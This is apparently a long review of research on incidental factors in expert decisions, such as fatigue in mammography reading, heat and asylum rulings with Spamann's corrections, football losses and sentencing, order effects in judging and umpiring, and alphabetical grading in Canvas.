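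One of the Swedish researchers, Emil Persson, had previously led a study of an orthopedic clinic where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40 percent to 20 percent between the first and last patient of a half-day shift. The team assumed that published effects like this one were exaggerated, so they planned the nurse study to detect an effect half as large, 10 percentage points, but found nothing close to that. The better evidence fits an effect of zero to 5 percentage points for professionals on an ordinary shift.

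### Watching for rare targets

Research on the vigilance decrement began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. In a follow-up experiment, Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Some psychologists attribute the drop to overload, because constant attention exhausts people, and others to underload, because the task is so dull that their minds wander. The findings led to rules such as the European Union's requirement that airport baggage screeners take a break from the images every 20 to 30 minutes.

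Breast cancer screening seems a likely place for such an effect, because fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. In England, two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches and in the same order. If attention fades, both readers will be at their worst for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, therefore planned a trial in which one reader would read some batches in reverse order. The readers should then disagree more often, and at least one of them should be fresh for every woman.

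The results appeared in Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Software randomized 37,688 batches of mammograms from nearly 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the difference (−0.02 to 0.04) just excludes an increase of that size. The readers also did not disagree more often when they worked in opposite orders.

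But the typical batch covered only 35 women, about 40 minutes' work at the average speed, which is barely long enough for Mackworth's effect to begin. Many readers went through several batches without stopping. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, joined these batches into sessions, which ended when a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. This gave them sessions of up to 200 cases, from 360 readers and over a million women. They also had records of cancers diagnosed from symptoms in the three years after screening, so they could count cancers that the readers had missed.

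The cancer detection rate did not change significantly between the start of a session and the 200th case. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 percent at the start to 3.99 percent at the 40th case, 3.69 percent at the 100th and 3.24 percent at the 200th. The time readers spent on each woman's case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. In a program that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates is 28,400 recalls a year.

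Both readers recalled fewer women as they went on, even when they read the same batch in opposite directions, so the order of the women does not explain the fall in recalls. It also does not come from quick, lenient readers choosing longer sessions, because it appeared in sessions of every length.

### A threshold shift in England and Norway

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate the readers' discrimination from their threshold for recall, and found that discrimination stayed about the same while the threshold rose. In principle, readers with a higher threshold must miss some additional cancers, but they may miss very few, because the women a slightly stricter reader no longer recalls are those with only faint signs. Readers in England recall many such women, and nearly all of them turn out to be healthy.

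Radiologists in Norway missed more cancers later in a sitting, but they also raised fewer false alarms. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 200th case in a sitting, false alarms fell from 540 to 390 per 10,000 readings, and detected cancers fell from 40 to 36. The share of women with cancer whom the radiologists flagged fell from 88.6 to 84.8 percent, while the share of healthy women they correctly passed rose from 94.8 to 96.2 percent.

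Putting these percentages into the formulas of signal detection theory gives a discrimination of 2.83 standard deviations at the 10th case and 2.80 at the 200th, while the threshold rises by about 0.16 standard deviations. So the Norwegian radiologists could still tell cancer from non-cancer about as well at the 200th case, but they required slightly stronger signs of it. They missed about one more cancer for every 37 false alarms they avoided.

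Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same shift had worse results in Norway because radiologists there were at a different point on the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. They admit that other differences between the studies complicate the comparison. English women are screened every three years and Norwegian women every two, and the readers found 8.8 cancers per thousand women in the English study and 4.2 in the Norwegian one.

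England and Norway may not differ at all. The estimated odds ratio for detection in England was 0.998 for every five additional cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8 percent in the odds of finding a cancer, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. This interval includes the Norwegian fall of 10 percent, so "no significant change" in England does not rule out a small loss.

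The Norwegian figures leave out cancers that both radiologists missed, so the true share detected must be lower. The first three cases in a sitting also had nearly twice as many detected cancers as those after the 66th, probably because radiologists started with images that colleagues had flagged as suspicious. Backmann and colleagues dropped the first three cases from their main models, but some of the trend could still arise if radiologists also sorted later cases this way to a lesser degree.

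Tiredness may not cause the shift. After a long run of normal images, a reader may expect the next one to be normal and end the search sooner. Breaks partly undo the shift. Readers began the day with a recall rate of about 5 percent, and after breaks of 20 minutes or more they restarted at about 4.7 percent on average. Whatever the cause, a woman with borderline signs was more likely to get further tests if her images came up early.

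Mammography also lacks some features that make vigilance fail. Unlike a radar signal, a mammogram stays on the screen, and its readers choose their own pace and breaks. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection declined over time only when the images came quickly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their result holds for other monitoring tasks, though they think it probably holds where radiologists and pathologists set their own pace.

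### Sleepy judges and radiologists after a night shift

The best-known claim about sleep and legal decisions comes from a study of the start of daylight saving time, when the night from Saturday to Sunday is an hour shorter. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017), Cho, Barnes and Guanara proposed that judges who have lost sleep punish more severely. Using data from 1992 to 2003, they compared US federal court sentences on the Monday after the change with those on the previous and following Mondays. Sentences on the "sleepy Monday" were about 5 percent longer (p = 0.005). The Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences* adds that the analysis covered only sentence length and left out alternatives such as probation.

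Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that Cho and colleagues' published result came from a different statistical model than the one their article described. The described model was better in theory and gave no significant effect. Even in the model they used, the effect shrank and lost significance once Spamann accounted for the judge's choice whether to send the defendant to prison at all. The original result was also significant only when the control variables were included.

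The strongest evidence against the claim came from new data. Spamann did not find the effect in sentences from 2004 to 2016. The working-paper version of the comment (Spamann 2017) reported that sentences in those years were, if anything, shorter on average on sleepy Mondays. The original p-value of 0.005 is valid only if the researchers ran a single analysis.

We can infer little about serious sleep loss from this study's failure, because losing an hour is minor and some judges will have gone to bed earlier. Radiologists after a night shift are a better test. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read bone X-rays once during a normal day and once on the morning after an overnight shift. Their diagnostic accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after the night shift. An ordinary day's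 work had a much smaller effect in a similar experiment, where 40 readers looked for fractures and scored 0.885 before work and 0.852 after it.

Unlike the change in mammography, this is a loss of discrimination, so adjusting the threshold would not have made up for it. The experiment was small, however, and used test images. An overnight shift also combines lost sleep with long hours and working against the body clock, so the result can't be attributed to lost sleep alone.

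Hospital records show a similar pattern. In a study of 8,062 images read by 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours, senior doctors made major corrections to 2 percent of the reports from the last two hours, compared with 1 percent of earlier ones. The hour of the day mattered less in English breast screening, where women whose mammograms were read in the evening were 7 percent more likely to be recalled. At a recall rate of 4 percent, that is an increase of about 0.3 percentage points. The readers found cancers at about the same rate at all hours.

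## Temperature, weather and mood

Weather offers a cleaner test than tiredness, because when a court schedules a hearing months ahead, nobody knows whether the day will be hot. Heyes and Saberian studied US asylum cases completed between 2000 and 2004. They compared cases from the same city and month of the year, and adjusted for the judge, the applicant's nationality, air pollution and other features of the weather. They found the fall of 1.075 percentage points per 10°F mentioned earlier. An applicant's chance of success was about 6 points lower on a day of 85 to 90°F than on a day of 50 to 55°F.

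The result was surprising because the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings. They could have felt the heat only on the way to work or during a break, though it may have affected the applicants and their lawyers instead. Heyes and Saberian did not settle on a mechanism, but they cited research linking heat to bad moods and to caution about risk. They also checked the temperature on neighboring days and at the most distant weather station, and neither predicted the rulings.

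### Errors in the asylum data

Spamann reran the analysis from the published data and code, then corrected it step by step.

| Version of the analysis | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 206,924 | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Right cities and local time | 202,963 | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
| Cases from 2001 restored, distant pollution readings removed | 248,587 | −0.48 | −1.14 to 0.04 |
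| Official records, judges' rulings only | 138,938 | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| Years 1990 to 2019, with hearing dates | 606,754 | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

These intervals are wider than the one Heyes and Saberian's own standard error implies, because the calculation treats all cases from one city as a single block. This is safer here because a warm January in a city often comes before a warm February, so the months are not independent, and New York alone supplied a quarter of the cases. With these wider intervals, the effect was no longer significant after the first correction.

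The first correction fixed errors in the place and time of the readings. Seven courts had readings from the wrong city. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had data from Arlington, Texas. Heyes and Saberian also meant to average the temperature from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., but their data used Greenwich time. In Los Angeles in winter, that window runs from 10 p.m. the evening before to 8 a.m. The original sample left out all 47,555 cases from 2001, because the analysis required readings of three pollutants and had no carbon monoxide readings for that year. The last error in the original sample was counting withdrawn and abandoned applications as denials.

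Each of these corrections shrank the estimate. If heat made judges harsher, most of them should have increased it, because matching a court to the wrong city's weather and including cases that no judge decided both usually dilute a real effect. One decrease could be luck, but the whole sequence is what one would expect if the original figure came from chance and error.

Spamann also replaced the date on which a case was completed with the date of the last hearing. In 40 percent of the cases that judges decided, completion came after the last hearing, sometimes because the judge had taken the case away to write a decision. Judges can choose when to write, and Spamann suggested to Roodman that this could look like an effect of heat if some judges, who dislike refusing people to their faces, put off denials and write them on days when it is too hot to go out. Neither man treats this as an established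 explanation, but using the hearing date avoids the problem because courts set it long in advance.

The estimate for 1990 to 2019 is positive, at 0.3 points, but its interval just includes zero and nobody had predicted an effect in that direction, so it does not show that heat makes judges generous. The interval does rule out a fall of a full point. Even if the true effect were 0.3 points, it would be tiny next to the differences between judges, since grant rates among the middle half of judges span more than 20 points.

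### The reply and Roodman's verdict

In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) fixed several of the errors and accepted that their result did not extend to other decades. But they called their main findings for the original period "qualitatively unchanged". They now estimated a fall of 0.97 points per 10°F (standard error 0.48).

This figure depends on the reply's exclusion of Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. Spamann had not proposed this change, and when he put them back into the same analysis, the estimate fell to 0.37 points with a standard error of 0.38. Heyes and Saberian defended the exclusion by pointing to a 1996 law for people fleeing coercive population control, which in practice meant China's one-child policy. The law capped these grants at 1,000 a year, and they argued that judges assessed such claims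 by different criteria and that the circumstances were easier to prove.

Roodman reads this as a claim that judges had less discretion in Chinese cases, so heat would matter less. He finds it unconvincing because judges differed as widely over Chinese applicants as over others. One judge never granted them asylum, and another did so 90 percent of the time. If judges had little discretion, the effect of heat among Chinese applicants should also be near zero, but Roodman found it to be strongly positive. By a rough weighted average of the published estimates, the grant rate rose about 1.5 percentage points per 10°F. Heyes and Saberian would therefore need to explain why heat hurt most applicants but helped Chinese ones.

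Roodman concludes that "filtration", by which he means publication bias and flexible analysis, is the only viable explanation for all the results together. Neither requires dishonesty. His reasons include the lack of a plan fixed in advance, the late exclusion of a group that the first paper had included, and the lack of a theory of why heat would matter in one sample and not in larger ones. He also notes that the asylum analysis contained six measures of weather and three of pollution. In related papers, Heyes and his colleagues had presented pollution as the cause and weather as a control variable, but here they did the reverse.

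Choosing among nine measures could easily produce the revised result. If the nine were independent and none had any effect, at least one would look significant 37 percent of the time, and the revised estimate is only just significant (p = 0.04). The original estimate is harder to explain this way. Even on Spamann's wider interval, it lies about 2.7 standard errors from zero, and at least one of nine independent measures with no effect would land that far out only about 6 percent of the time. So filtration probably also involved other choices, or journals selecting from many studies. The data errors also contributed to the original estimate.

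Roodman's verdict is more reasonable, and it depends more on the 30-year sample than on any judgment about how the first result arose. The best point in favor of the reply is that its estimate held up in most of the alternative analyses Heyes and Saberian tried, but their original estimate had also held up in those analyses before the corrections removed most of it.

### Parole boards and criminal courts

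Both sides of the dispute also looked at other tribunals. *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (Evans and Siminski, 2021) applied a similar method to 2.8 million cases in New South Wales, Australia. In the table below, a positive number means that hotter days brought more outcomes that were bad for the prisoner, defendant or applicant.

| Decisions | Bad outcomes per extra 10°F (points) | 95 percent interval |
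|---|---|---|
| California parole, 2012–15, original | +1.56 | 0.64 to 2.48 |
| California parole, 2012–15, corrected by Heyes and Saberian | +3.57 | 1.90 to 5.23 |
| California parole, 2016–19, Roodman's test | +0.42 | −1.11 to 1.95 |
| US asylum, 1990–2019 | −0.30 | −0.82 to 0.01 |
| US federal courts, prison or not, 1992–2003 | +0.12 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| New South Wales, guilty or not, 1994–2019 | +0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |

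The parole result at first looked like independent support for an effect of heat, and it grew when Heyes and Saberian dropped hearings that had ended without a clear decision. Roodman then ran the corrected analysis unchanged on records from the next four years, and the effect nearly vanished. The two periods differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless some selection process had filtered the first result. The newer data rule out the corrected estimate of 3.57 points but are too imprecise to rule out the original estimate of 1.56.

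The federal sentencing data are much more informative. They cover about 470,000 decisions and also show no effect on the length of prison terms, with an interval from 0.72 percent shorter to 0.61 percent longer per 10°F. Heyes and Saberian replied that this was not very surprising, because immigration judges have unusually wide discretion. Roodman accepts that they may have more, but federal judges also have to weigh many factors that point to no single correct sentence. The standard error of the sentencing estimate was about a fifth of the one in the reply's asylum analysis, which should make a weaker effect easier to detect.

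The Australian estimate is the most precise, but many of the outcomes it covers were hardly in doubt. Overall, 89 percent of cases ended in a guilty verdict, and among drink-driving cases, the largest group, 99 percent did, so irritability could hardly have raised that rate. Evans and Siminski therefore also examined different types of crime and the severity of punishment. They again found no effect of temperature, nor any sign that very hot days were different. Their main result held in most of the alternative analyses, though not all. An extra 10 millimeters of rain went with a guilty rate only about 0.06 percentage points lower, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

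Two other studies did find harsher decisions in the heat. In Texas, judges dismissed fewer cases on days above 90°F. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that their sentences were 6.5 percent longer on such days and their fines about 4 percent higher. The Texas study found no clear effect on prosecutors' charges. In India, an analysis of 910,000 criminal cases found that the conviction rate rose by 1.1 percentage points, from a baseline of about 18 percent, on days above 99.9°F.

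Roodman points out that nobody has examined these two studies as closely as the asylum paper, so an undetected error remains possible. They could also be right without contradicting the null results, because both concern extreme heat. An analysis that assumes every 10°F increase has the same effect, as Spamann's did, could miss an effect that begins only at 90°F. In India, the effect was larger in courts with poor buildings, where cooling is presumably less reliable. The Indian researchers acknowledge that heat may have changed the behavior of witnesses, defendants and prosecutors as well as judges.

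The best guess is that temperature has no effect on the decisions of professionals in well-cooled buildings, though the federal and Australian intervals allow an effect of up to about a third of a percentage point per 10°F toward harsher decisions. A day 30°F hotter than another would therefore change the outcome in at most one case in 100.

### Heat and air inside the room

Outdoor temperature is a poor guide to how a hot room affects people. Design standards for US federal courts call for courtrooms at 75°F in summer, so a judge working on an 80°F day and another working on a 95°F day may sit at the same indoor temperature. The weather studies therefore measure the effects of being outdoors, on the journey to work or a walk at lunchtime, more than the effects of the room. A building system controls indoor conditions directly, and only experiments that change those conditions can measure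 their effect.

Evans and Siminski summarize several such experiments. In one from 1978, researchers varied a room's temperature while holding its humidity constant, and students learned and remembered best at 72°F (22°C). In a later meta-analysis of 24 studies, performance peaked at almost the same temperature and was about 9 percent lower at 86°F (30°C).

That figure concerns tasks such as memory tests and office work, and it does not mean 9 percent more wrong verdicts. Suppose a hot room reduced the discrimination of the code reviewer in the earlier example by 9 percent. As a rough estimate from signal detection theory, the reviewer would miss about 9 of the 50 faulty pieces instead of 8, and would wrongly reject about 9 of the 50 sound ones instead of 8. The number of approvals would stay the same, so the reviewer would let through slightly more bad work without becoming more favorable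 to whoever submitted it.

Heat might also shift the reviewer's threshold. Evans and Siminski describe five consumer studies by Cheema and Patrick, which found that people in warmer conditions relied more on rules of thumb. Another team found that warmth made consumers more likely to conform to other people's choices, although this depended on how well they knew those people. Either tendency could push a reviewer toward the usual answer, which is approval for someone who checks requests that are nearly always harmless and rejection for an asylum judge who refuses most applicants.

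A broader test gives less reason to expect such shifts. *Destructive Behavior, Judgment, and Economic Decision-making under Thermal Stress* (Almås, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2019) measured many kinds of economic choice under heat and found most of them largely unaffected. But heat did make people more willing to destroy other participants' assets, especially in Kenya among those living through heightened political conflict. So heat may increase hostility where people already have a reason for it, without changing their judgment in general. Because the experiment measured so many outcomes, this single positive result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

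No court study measured the temperature at the judge's desk, so any range for a hot room is a rough judgment. If the whole Indian effect came from a third of the courts, those without working cooling, the effect there would be about 3 points. In the calculation for the code reviewer, the share of faulty work that passes rises by 2 to 3 points. A reasonable range for the effect of a room at 86°F rather than 72°F is therefore zero to 3 points. This range applies both to errors and to any lean in one direction, and it is much less certain than the range for outdoor heat.

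Research on air has mostly concerned outdoor pollution. Evans and Siminski cite a study of Israeli students who scored lower in high-stakes exams when levels of fine particles or carbon monoxide were high on exam day. Heyes and various colleagues have linked pollution to stock returns in New York, mistakes by baseball umpires and the quality of speeches in the Canadian parliament. Researchers in this area switch between the same weather and pollution measures, so their work is open to the worry Roodman raised about the asylum paper. After Spamann corrected the places and times in that paper's data, the three pollutants together had no significant effect on asylum grants (p = 0.11).

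Carbon dioxide builds up indoors as people breathe, and ventilation removes it. The court studies did not record carbon dioxide levels or ventilation in the courtroom, so their null results put no limit on how much stale air could affect a decision. The exam results suggest that bad air can impair thinking, but fine particles and carbon monoxide harm the body in different ways than carbon dioxide does, so the size of their effect is a poor guide to the size of carbon dioxide's.

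### Weather, football and mood

Mood is the most common explanation for any effect of weather on judgment, but like decision fatigue, it could account for either harsher or more lenient rulings. Evans and Siminski's review includes a study in which pleasant spring weather improved people's mood and memory, and another in which bad weather improved the memory of shoppers in Sydney. Some research finds that people work better on rainy days because they have fewer distractions. The effect of weather on mood also differs greatly from person to person.

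Sports results are a better way to study mood, because a football score is unrelated to a judge's cases and does not affect the air in the building. Chen and Loecher (2016), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, examined 1.5 million US decisions over three decades. On the day after the local National Football League (NFL) team lost, immigration judges denied an additional 1.4 percent of asylum petitions, and federal district judges gave prison sentences 0.6 percent longer, or about 11 extra days on a five-year term.

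The asylum figure could mean that the denial rate rises by 1.4 percentage points or by 1.4 percent of its starting value. The second effect is smaller because the denial rate is below 100 percent, so the estimate implies a rise of at most 1.4 points.

Some details are consistent with an effect of mood. The effect on district judges appeared larger among those likely to follow the NFL, as one would expect if disappointment were the cause. Asylum applicants without a lawyer bore most of the effect. Perhaps a lawyer's argument limits the influence of a judge's mood, or perhaps applicants without a lawyer more often had borderline cases. The results for probation fit less well, because terms were 5 percent shorter after a loss, which looks like leniency. Harsher sentencing could still explain this if judges imprisoned some people who would otherwise have received long probation, but that is a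 guess.

Chen and Loecher also report that bad weather has an effect similar to a team's loss. This is hard to reconcile with Spamann's results for the same two kinds of judges. He tested temperature, humidity, rain, cloud, wind and air pressure together, and found no significant effect on asylum grants, the choice of prison or the length of sentences. His analysis does not clearly exclude effects as small as 0.6 percent on sentence length, so both papers could be correct about sentencing, and it has no bearing on the football results.

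Eren and Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave sentences roughly 6.4 percent longer after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team, about ten times the effect on federal prison terms. Judges in Louisiana may feel more strongly about their team, and they may have more freedom in juvenile cases. But one state's juvenile courts produce far fewer decisions than the 1.5 million that Chen and Loecher had, so publication bias could have exaggerated this estimate more.

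Both studies also left researchers many choices, such as which sport to use, how many days to count after a game and whether to separate expected losses from surprising ones. The history of the asylum paper shows how much such choices can matter. A convincing test would apply the exact rule from one of these studies to later seasons, as Roodman did with the parole data. Until someone does this, the credible range for the effect of a lost game is zero to 1.4 points on a yes-or-no decision and zero to about 1 percent on the length of a sentence, with the Louisiana figure as an outlier.

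A lost game is also a weak and uneven way to change judges' moods. Many judges do not care about football, which lowers the average effect. If half of them ignored the result, an average effect of 1.4 points would mean an effect of nearly 3 points among the rest. Something that upset or cheered every reviewer could have a larger effect than the football studies found, but it is unknown how much larger, because the studies observed games and did not measure anyone's mood.

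## The order of cases and the choice of reviewer

The order of cases and the choice of reviewer are incidental conditions that are much easier to control than the weather or anyone's mood. Whoever manages a queue decides both, even if only by keeping the software's default settings.

An order effect is a change in a judgment that comes from the case's place in a sequence or from the cases before it. Researchers have described at least four kinds:

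- A position effect depends on how far into the sequence a case comes, as when a grader becomes stricter towards the bottom of the pile.
- In a contrast effect, a decent case looks worse after an excellent one and better after a terrible one.
- Assimilation works the other way, because a good or bad impression of the last case carries over to the next.
- Expecting alternation is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after several heads. A reviewer who thinks this way and has just approved a case expects the next one to be bad before even opening it.

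Suppose a reviewer privately marks each piece of code out of 10 and approves anything that scores 5 or more. The twentieth piece deserves exactly 5, so a small influence could decide whether it is approved. Its chance of approval would depend on the nineteenth piece as follows.

| Nineteenth piece | Contrast | Assimilation | Expecting alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 9, approved | Much lower | Much higher | Lower |
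| Worth 5.1, approved | No change | No change | Lower |
| Worth 4.9, rejected | No change | No change | Higher |
| Worth 1, rejected | Much higher | Much lower | Higher |

A position effect would be the same in every row, but it would change if the twentieth piece came second. The two middle rows distinguish the theories best. Pieces worth 5.1 and 4.9 are almost equal in quality, so only a reviewer who expects verdicts to alternate would treat the next piece differently depending on which one came before it.

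### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The best evidence on how one verdict affects the next comes from *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016), which covers three professions. For the first, the researchers used 150,357 US asylum decisions that 357 judges made between 1985 and 2013. Their model was

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁·Y(t−1) + controls,

where Y is 1 if the judge grants asylum and 0 if not, and t is the case's place in the judge's sequence. If judges look only at the merits and the cases arrive in random order, β₁ should be zero. A negative β₁ means that judges tend to switch.

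The courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they came in, so judges can't choose which case comes next. Strong cases sometimes arrive in waves, for instance when a war breaks out, but waves would make consecutive decisions more alike. The researchers also adjusted for the recent grant rates of the judge and of other judges in the same court.

Across all the decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous case than if they had denied it. Some judges grant or refuse nearly every applicant from certain countries, so order can make little difference in those cases. Among judges who granted between 20 and 80 percent of similar cases, the gap was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.3 points when the two cases also fell on the same day and had begun in the same way (some applicants come forward themselves, while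 others apply only after the authorities catch them). In this last group, the gap was three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality, at about 6 points compared with 2.

Chen and colleagues had a reason for each restriction, and they found almost no switching among extreme judges or between cases that had begun differently. But 3.3 points is one of the largest of several estimates from the same data, and the largest estimate in such a set is usually too high.

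The gap is also larger than the share of applicants the habit affects. The share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the habit is −2β₁·a(1 − a), where a is the overall grant rate. The researchers calculate a share of 1.6 percent for the 3.3-point gap. For all judges, with a gap of 0.5 points and a grant rate of 29 percent, the formula gives 0.2 percent.

Someone who could put a hopeless case directly before an important one would also gain less than 3.3 points, because ordinary cases often follow a denial anyway. At a grant rate of 40 percent, roughly what the 1.6 percent figure implies, following a denial raises a case's chances by 1.3 points compared with the average, and following a grant lowers them by 2 points.

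The loan data come from an experiment in India by the economists Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Working loan officers, with ten years' experience on average, each reviewed six old applications in random order and approved or rejected them. Some officers earned a flat 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the loan had turned out well, and nothing for a rejection. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before. Among those with moderate approval rates in their other sessions, the gap was 23 points. Under two other pay schemes, which rewarded accuracy, the gap fell to 5 points for the moderate officers and was indistinguishable from zero for officers as a whole.

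The experiment's design could have produced some switching by itself. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one more likely to be bad. But the officers were poor at telling the two apart, approving 78 percent of the good loans and 62 percent of the bad, so the design alone would create a gap of only about half a point. Officers who had worked out the pattern would also have switched most when accuracy paid, but the officers switched least then.

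Baseball umpires provide the clearest evidence of error, because cameras record where each pitch went. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the pitch passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. In about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, even for pitches in the same place. The gap was 1.5 points when no other pitch had come between the two calls. The gap was also 10 to 15 times larger for pitches within an inch and a half of the zone's edge than for obvious ones, as one would expect from a threshold shift.

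### Expectation or contrast

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both predict that reviewers will be more likely to reject a case that follows a good one. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues added the quality of the previous case to their model of judges' and loan officers' decisions. If contrast were the cause, a very strong case should hurt the next applicant more than a barely adequate one, even if both were approved. They found that the previous verdict predicted the next one but the previous case's quality had no reliable effect, which is the pattern in the last column of the table above.

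The test could not rule out contrast. The researchers had only rough measures of quality, and the verdict may better reflect how good the case looked to the judge. A more general version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people react more strongly when they are sure the last case was good, also makes the same predictions as contrast. Umpires were slightly more likely to switch after an obvious strike, which fits either theory. The two effects can also work together, if someone who expects a bad case then sees the next one as worse than it is.

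Chen and colleagues had stronger evidence against an informal quota. Judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials, but a grant followed by a denial made no significant difference. A judge rationing grants would treat the two mixed sequences alike, since each contains one grant. The same test failed for the loan officers, though it was weak because each session had only six decisions.

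A wish to look fair is also an unlikely explanation for the loan officers, because nobody outside the experiment would see the order of their decisions. Umpires switched more often after correct calls than after mistakes, which is the reverse of what would happen if they felt guilty about a harsh call and gave the batter the next one.

Interviews offer more support for contrast. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025) studied admission and hiring processes that assigned candidates to evaluators and time slots more or less at random. An earlier version of the paper covered about 29,000 one-to-one interviews for a prestigious study grant. Evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were stronger, and the candidate immediately before had the most influence. Evaluators with limited places to fill may have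 good reason to compare candidates, but that would not explain why the previous candidate matters most.

Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate the resulting tendency to switch between yes and no votes at up to 40 percent. If this is relative to the usual share of yes votes, and that share is 25 percent, for example, the effect is 10 percentage points. That would be larger than any of the asylum estimates, perhaps because an interviewer's idea of a good candidate is vaguer than the legal definition of a refugee.

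An irrelevant number can also influence a judgment through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Chen and colleagues cite research, including work by Guthrie and others from 2000, in which judges read descriptions of cases. They say this research suggests that anchoring plays some role in judges' decisions, but note that the samples are small.

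Experiments on paper can show whether anchoring occurs, because the researcher controls which number each judge sees, but they are a poor guide to its size in a real hearing, where the judge has hours of evidence and other numbers to consider. Anchoring also acts on amounts, such as a prison term or a score, so its effect can't be converted directly into a percentage-point change in how often reviewers approve or reject. A number on a reviewer's screen, like a highlighted button, is incidental only if it carries no information.

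### Grading in alphabetical order

A long queue is enough to produce position effects, and universities have millions of such queues. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li studied coursework from 2014 to 2022 at a large public university. Canvas is the most widely used system in the United States and Canada for collecting and grading assignments. By default, its grading screen lists students alphabetically by surname, so a grader who clicks "next" each time reaches Anderson early and Zhang late.

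The main analysis used about 10 million grades and adjusted for each student's academic record and background, and for how strict each grader was. Submissions that a grader reached between 50th and 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Comments on these later submissions were also more negative and less polite, even after adjusting for the score. Students whose work was graded later asked for a regrade more often. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign that the grading had become less accurate. They may be right, but curt comments could also lead students to contest fair grades.

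The drop in grades later in the order could partly reflect graders' own choices. Those who did not grade alphabetically chose their own order, and some may have left the weakest-looking work until last. Surnames provide a better test because they largely determine a student's position when grading is alphabetical. Under alphabetical grading, students with surnames beginning with A were eighth on average, and those with Z were fortieth.

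UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), a University of Michigan article on the university's own records, gives the result on a 100-point scale. When graders worked in alphabetical order, students with surnames from A to E scored 0.3 points higher than when the order was haphazard, and students late in the alphabet scored 0.3 points lower. According to the broadcaster KQED, the 0.6-point gap is between surnames from A to E and those from U to Z. About 5 percent of graders worked from Z to A, and the gap reversed for their students. This is strong evidence that the order was responsible, since prejudice against certain names or a real difference in ability would not reverse with the grading order.

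The paper's text puts the surname effect at about 0.15 standard deviations in each direction, but its graph shows no more than 0.02. The graph must be closer to the truth, because a total gap of 0.3 standard deviations would be larger than the entire fall between the first ten submissions and the fifties, and most students' surnames move them much less than that in the grading order. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations fits the 0.6 points if scores on a typical assignment have a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points. On that scale, the full position effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about 3 or 4 points.

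As far as anyone knows, nobody designed Canvas to favor students whose surnames come early in the alphabet. Alphabetical order makes names easy to find, and the four largest learning management systems, which together have over 90 percent of the US and Canadian market, all use it for grading. A random order would have produced the same decline in grades down the list, but it would have affected different students each time, whereas a fixed order makes the same students lose a little on every assignment. The pattern also appeared in course grades.

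Appearing later can raise or lower an item's score, depending on its quality. In an experiment described in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 online workers rated the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, but the best item scored somewhat higher. People seem to avoid extreme scores early on, in case something better or worse is coming, and to spread their scores out after a few items, once they know the range.

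This is learning, which could be over within a few cases, whereas a decline across 60 assignments looks more like tiredness or impatience. Jiaxin Pei, the Canvas study's lead author, suspects fatigue, but the records don't measure it. Both results imply that weak work does best near the start of a queue.

### How far apart reviewers are

The order in which cases are reviewed usually matters much less than who reviews them. *New York City Immigration Judges ranked by Asylum Denial Rates for Chinese*, from TRAC, a data center at Syracuse University, covers 34 judges in the fiscal years 2000 to 2005. Each had decided at least 100 cases of Chinese applicants with lawyers. One judge granted asylum in 5.5 percent of these cases and another in 93.1 percent. The middle 18 judges had grant rates from 26 to 68 percent.

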